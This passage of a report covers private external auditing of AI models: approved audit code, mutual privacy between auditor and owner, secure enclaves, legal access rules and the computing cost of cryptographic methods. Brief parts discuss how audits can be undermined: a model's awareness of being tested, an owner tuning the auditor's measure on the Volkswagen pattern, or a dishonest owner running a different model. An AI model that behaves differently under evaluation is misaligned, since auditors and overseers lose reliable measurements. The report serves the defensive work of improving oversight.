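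Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from prompts and minimal information to full white-box access and comprehensive information. They would use the highest level when a model has a large jump in capabilities, when a release decision depends on the evaluation, or when privacy tools can support that access. They add that these tools will probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome first.

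Auditors could in principle run most of these tests through approved code. Casper and colleagues say auditors have "de facto white-box" access when they can run any process on a system but can't copy the model's parameters, and they cite OpenMined's mock-data method as a possible way to provide it. The method best suits tests with a defined procedure and a short answer.

| Test | Could approved code run it? |
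|---|---|
| Using gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave | Yes. The program returns the inputs it finds. |
| Fine-tuning to bring out suppressed abilities | Yes, if the owner provides the computing power. The altered model stays with the owner. |
| Probing for a concept chosen in advance | Yes. The program returns an accuracy score. |
| Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested | Yes, if the program may change activations. |
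| Looking for unexpected behaviour in chains of thought | Partly. A program can search for known phrases, but someone has to read the text to notice anything new. |
| Studying internal test reports and development methods | No. The auditor needs the documents. |

An auditor could include a language model in the submitted program to read the chains of thought and summarise anything odd. But the owner would find it harder to check a written summary for secrets than to check a single number.

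Numerical results can also leak secrets. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor who received the products of a model's weights and activations might be able to reconstruct its parameters, so the owner has good reason to review code that accesses the model's internals. This risk is mostly theoretical so far, because EleutherAI left gradients and activations for future work and the 2026 Gemini evaluation used only prompts and replies.

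### What the owner learns from reading the code

The owner's review protects the model, but it also shows the owner what the auditor is looking for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict using sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model owner wants to keep private and Rₑ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Likewise, Pₑ is what the evaluator wants to keep private and Rₘ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

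Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅.

The evaluator and the model's owner each need something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's internals, and the owner may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that it stays within agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues criticise OpenMined's 2023 proposal because the owner views and approves all the audit code, so the proposal protects only the owner's secrets.

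They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform outside the test. An AI company would not need such software, because it controls the system and usually knows when a test is taking place. A company that knew the auditor's chosen measure could also improve that measure without fixing the underlying problem.

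With logs the danger is a little different, because code that counts conversations about self-harm among teenagers would alert the company to a possible scandal. The company might fix the problem, but it might also refuse the request or prepare its defence before the auditor had any results. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes the terms can withdraw.

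Letting the owner see how the auditor tests a model may improve the audit. After reading an audit of one of its models by ARC (now called METR), Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but argue that an owner could provide much of this help by giving the auditor more access and information.

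Bucknall and colleagues also consider the view that evaluations should be open to public scrutiny, so that outsiders can judge their quality. They suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators instead, or that only tests on sensitive subjects, such as national security, should stay private.

### Ways to limit the owner's control

Bucknall and colleagues outline three possible solutions to the mutual privacy problem. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the model's owner has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might one day let a company prove that it is not logging an evaluator's prompts, though Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that achieved this. The third option is a secure enclave, which the Gemini evaluation has since used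 to hide an evaluator's prompts from the model's owner.

Even when the prompts are hidden, each side's program may contain sensitive code. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact the sensitive parts. They reason that even secret code consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The two sides agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the redacted parts use only operations on the list, and the other side approves the program on that basis. In the Gemini pilot, some of Google's code could not be checked this way.

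This is a promising way to hide an auditor's method, but a program made entirely of harmless operations could still calculate something that reveals the weights. An owner who approves redacted code would therefore want a strict limit on its output, such as one score per test. That limit would suit a benchmark much better than exploration.

Another option is to agree on rules before the audit starts and let software approve any request that meets them. For example, the owner could agree to accept every count that covers at least 100 users and stays within the privacy budget. The owner could then no longer refuse a question because the answer might be embarrassing. Some checks are simple enough to automate, such as catching counts that researchers forgot to round, which is one of the most common problems according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*. Rules like these would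 work for statistics about logs, but a rule that recognises a dangerous calculation on a model's internals is harder to write.

Faster approval would help even when the owner is willing. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck in double-blind evaluation is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computation. Dailymotion's researchers had avoided extensive legal review, but they were asking about a log of video recommendations, not handling a company's model. Shared standards might shorten the negotiations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported project that drew on 39 experts, sets out the security risks of six types of access so that companies and evaluators can start from the same terms.

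### When the law requires access

A law could take the decision away from the owner. Bucknall and colleagues cite Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. They also warn that a badly written requirement could go too far and put models' security at risk.

Experience with TikTok suggests that a legal right of access is not enough. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers access a platform's public data "without undue delay". TikTok provides this access to civil society groups through its Virtual Compute Environment, which resembles PySyft. Researchers first test queries on a sample of up to 5,000 records a day, then submit a script to run on all the public data. They receive only aggregated results.

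Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion*, describe how Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, tried to use the system before Germany's federal election in February 2025. It never received a results file. Its queries were stuck for months, and it had no way to track them or complain about the delay. The test sample covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers, so researchers could not use it to explore smaller ones. Because they saw only totals, they could not tell which records TikTok had left out.

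*Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)*, by the Slovak research institute KInIT, contains similar complaints: manual reviews that take days or weeks, little explanation when TikTok rejects a script, and no error logs to help researchers fix their code. TikTok's *Getting Started* guide describes a narrower check, in which the company reviews the results file to make sure the output is aggregated. Even if that is all TikTok does, researchers still depend on the company they are studying to release their results.

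OpenSAFELY uses much the same method with far better results. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), OpenSAFELY's checkers come from the institute and two other universities, and they explain what a researcher must change before a file can leave. They have little reason to fear what a study of patients might find, whereas TikTok's reviewers work for the company under study. OpenSAFELY also publishes every query, which is good for science but would reveal an auditor's plans.

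A law on AI audits would therefore have to set a deadline for reviewing each request and provide an independent body to settle disputes. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else rule on the objection. If the request went ahead unless the objection succeeded, the developer would have to justify a refusal and would no longer benefit from delay.

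## What private computation costs on large models

Methods of private computation differ widely in how long they take. A test that takes about a minute without privacy protection takes 12 seconds longer in a secure enclave, but could take months under homomorphic encryption. Most of that difference comes from a small part of the model's arithmetic.

### One step of a model, four ways

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it passes lists of numbers through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by matrices of weights and applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to 1:

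softmax(*z*)ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

On an ordinary chip, matrix multiplications take most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, reports that with cryptography, the non-linear functions take most of the time instead.

An enclave avoids the problem because its chips calculate on ordinary numbers behind a protected boundary. Its delays come from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the graphics chip (GPU), or between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each instruction sent to the GPU. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions per step, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5.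 Software that bundles the instructions removes most of this delay.

In multi-party computation, two machines hold shares *x*₁ and *x*₂ that add up to the secret number *x*. If the weights *W* are public, each machine multiplies its own share by *W*, and the results add up to *Wx*. This doesn't work for softmax, since exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) is not exp(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so the machines have to exchange messages. In one fast version, they reveal *x* + *r*, where *r* is a random mask, and finish the calculation with keys prepared in advance. Every number needs a fresh mask, because reusing one would reveal the difference between two numbers, so the keys take up a huge amount of space.

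Homomorphic encryption needs no such exchange, but the usual scheme for language models can only add and multiply, so it must replace exponentials and divisions with polynomials or repeated approximations. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's limited capacity, and restoring it takes a slow operation called bootstrapping. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed one softmax over 1,024 numbers at 44.1 seconds. They halved this by switching to a second encryption scheme for the division.

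With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner runs the model unencrypted on its own computers and then proves that it did so correctly. The owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and the proof shows that each layer's output follows from its input and those weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker. But the proof requires computation beyond the run itself, and the owner still sees the auditor's prompts because it needs them to run the model.

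### The same test under each method

Overhead here means the time a private run takes divided by the time an open run takes. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gets back 100 tokens for each, or 100,000 in total.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B produced 1,459 tokens per second in the open run and 1,239 in the enclave run. For multi-party computation, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on two GPUs, one for each party. A pass over 64 tokens, needed to produce the next one, took 10.6 seconds. For homomorphic encryption, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on GPUs.

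| Method | Time per token | Time for the test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.0007 seconds | 69 seconds | 1 |
| Secure enclave | 0.0008 seconds | 81 seconds | 1.18 |
| Multi-party computation | 10.6 seconds | 12 days | about 15,000 |
| Homomorphic encryption | up to 100 seconds | up to 116 days | up to about 146,000 |

None of these benchmarks included timings for zero-knowledge proofs, so the table leaves them out. The last two rows are rough, because the hardware and models differ and the open run handled many prompts at once. The multi-party row assumes that every token takes one 64-token pass. It also leaves out the keys, which take up 160 GB per pass and can be used only once, so the whole test would need 16 million GB of keys. Ma and colleagues treated the weights as public, and hiding them would add work.

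Estimates for homomorphic encryption also depend on what the system does. In its developers' tests, the newer *ROSETTA* was 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than *Cachemir*, a speedup that would cut the 116 days to about 55 at best. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each token under encryption, so the person who sent the prompt can stay offline until the reply is ready. It took 544 seconds per token on GPT-2 small, and its developers estimate that bootstrapping alone would take 26 minutes per token on Llama-3-8B. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results.

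Multiple-choice tests are much more realistic, because the model has to produce only one token per question. At Ma and colleagues' speed, 1,000 short questions would take about three hours. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a 128-token prompt through the model under homomorphic encryption in 366 seconds on one H100. A thousand such prompts would take just over four days.

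### Where the 5% figure comes from

In their account of the Gemini evaluation, Trask and colleagues say the enclave's computing overhead is less than 5%. They cite a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and report no measurement of their own.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues at Mozilla is the closest independent check because it used the same type of Google cloud machine, with one H100. Private computation made the test take 1.18 times as long for Mistral-7B and 1.21 times as long for the larger Qwen3-30B. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller speed loss of 4% to 8% on an H100, which shrank as the GPU processed more work at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for the newer H200.

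Software probably explains much of the disagreement. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai and may benefit from a low figure, tested NVIDIA's B200 chips. With a standard software package, an 8-billion-parameter model lost up to 39% of its speed, so a test would take up to 64% longer, because the GPU kept stopping while the processor copied each new token. After the developers moved that copying into the background, a 72-billion-parameter model ran at almost full speed.

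| Hardware | Model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1.52 to 1.64 |
| One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | about 1.01 |
| Four B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | about 1.02 |
| Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 1.03, or 1.17 with short replies |
| Eight B200s, adapted software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.02 to 1.12 |

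An overhead below 5% is achievable but not guaranteed. Safety tests often need only short replies, which had the highest overhead on the eight-GPU system. For the 1,000-prompt test, though, the difference between 5% and 21% overhead is only 11 seconds.

### Larger models and more GPUs

The H100 in the Gemini evaluation had 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, it could hold fewer than 80 billion parameters, because a model also needs working memory. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model across eight GPUs.

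That test measured the speed of a public model, with no auditor and no secret prompts. Nobody appears to have published a double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model larger than Gemini Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many machines, because frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

A trillion-parameter model could fit on a single machine with eight B200s. The machine has 8 × 183 = 1,464 GB of usable GPU memory, and a trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, which leaves some room to process prompts.

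Beyond that size, the work gets harder because NVIDIA's protected mode stops GPUs in different machines from sending data directly to each other, as they normally do. The data instead takes a slower, encrypted path through the main processor at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. They expect a new hardware standard to restore direct transfers eventually. Until then, an audit could tolerate a delay that would make a public chatbot unusable, because nobody is waiting for each reply.

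Auditors who fine-tune a model would face more overhead than those who only send prompts, because training moves more data between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 1.11 to 1.13 for most training runs on eight GPUs and 1.24 for one that used lower-precision numbers. Even the highest figure seems acceptable for a short fine-tuning test.

### Repackaging the model, and who pays

The engineering may cost far more than the extra computing time, because the owner has to move its model from the system that normally serves it into an enclave with restricted software. Some of Google's own code stayed in the Gemini evaluation because of the effort this takes.

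Even public models need adjustments. The background copying that Asad and Grunseid used was not yet standard in the main serving packages. NVIDIA's protected mode also disables precise timers and the usual tools for finding slow code on the GPU, because an attacker could use them to extract secrets. This leaves engineers with less information for working out why a model runs slowly. An owner could probably reuse much of this work for later models of the same design, so the cost of a single audit is a poor guide to the long-run cost.

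Under Trask and colleagues' design, either side can start the enclave and pay for it. The side that does so gains only one special power, which is the ability to switch it off. At an illustrative price of $10 per GPU-hour, the 81-second test would cost 23 cents. Reserving eight GPUs for an eight-hour day would cost $640, and they might sit idle for most of the day while people checked code.

The cryptographic methods differ in how they split the computing expense between the auditor and the model's owner. In two-party computation, each could run one machine, so the auditor would need a powerful server too. With homomorphic encryption or a zero-knowledge proof, the owner's computers do nearly all the work. A law requiring these methods would have to say who pays, or owners could fairly object to the expense.

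### If the auditor won't trust the hardware

If an auditor trusts the chips, computing cost is now a minor issue and no longer a good reason for an owner to refuse an audit. But the 2025 attacks on enclaves gave auditors a reason to want a method that doesn't depend on trusting hardware, and no such method is practical yet for frontier models.

Das and colleagues found that the size record for models run with full cryptographic protection has stood at 13 billion parameters since 2024, not counting models that use only some of their parameters for each token. They project that the fastest method would need about 115 seconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model and 384 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model. At those speeds, the 1,000-prompt test would take 133 days on the smaller model and 444 days on the larger one. An auditor could finish the smaller model's test in under two days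 by splitting the prompts among 100 pairs of machines. This would hardly reduce the total expense, because each token would still need about 1.4 TB of fresh keys and 58 GB of messages.

Private computation has other limits besides speed. Of the 62 systems in the review, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol. They keep an owner who does so from reading the auditor's prompts, but they don't prevent a dishonest owner from running a different model, which is often what the auditor is worried about. Only seven of the 62 run the model exactly as designed. The others approximate or modify it, so the auditor would be testing a slightly different model. The difference is usually small, but *ROSETTA* reports that an earlier system more than doubled a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

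Cryptography is more practical for the small models that companies use alongside their chatbots, such as filters for harmful requests. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, a text model with about 110 million parameters, in 1.15 seconds per input. At that speed, an auditor could put 1,000 inputs through a filter of similar size in about 19 minutes, but the two sides would have to prepare and store nearly 14 TB of keys.

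Owners could also use zero-knowledge proofs on only a sample of replies. Suppose an owner commits to all 1,000 replies, and the auditor then picks 50 at random for the owner to prove. If the owner had faked 100 of the 1,000, the chance that the sample would miss every fake is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The owner would produce only a twentieth of the proofs, though each would still have to cover a full run of the model.
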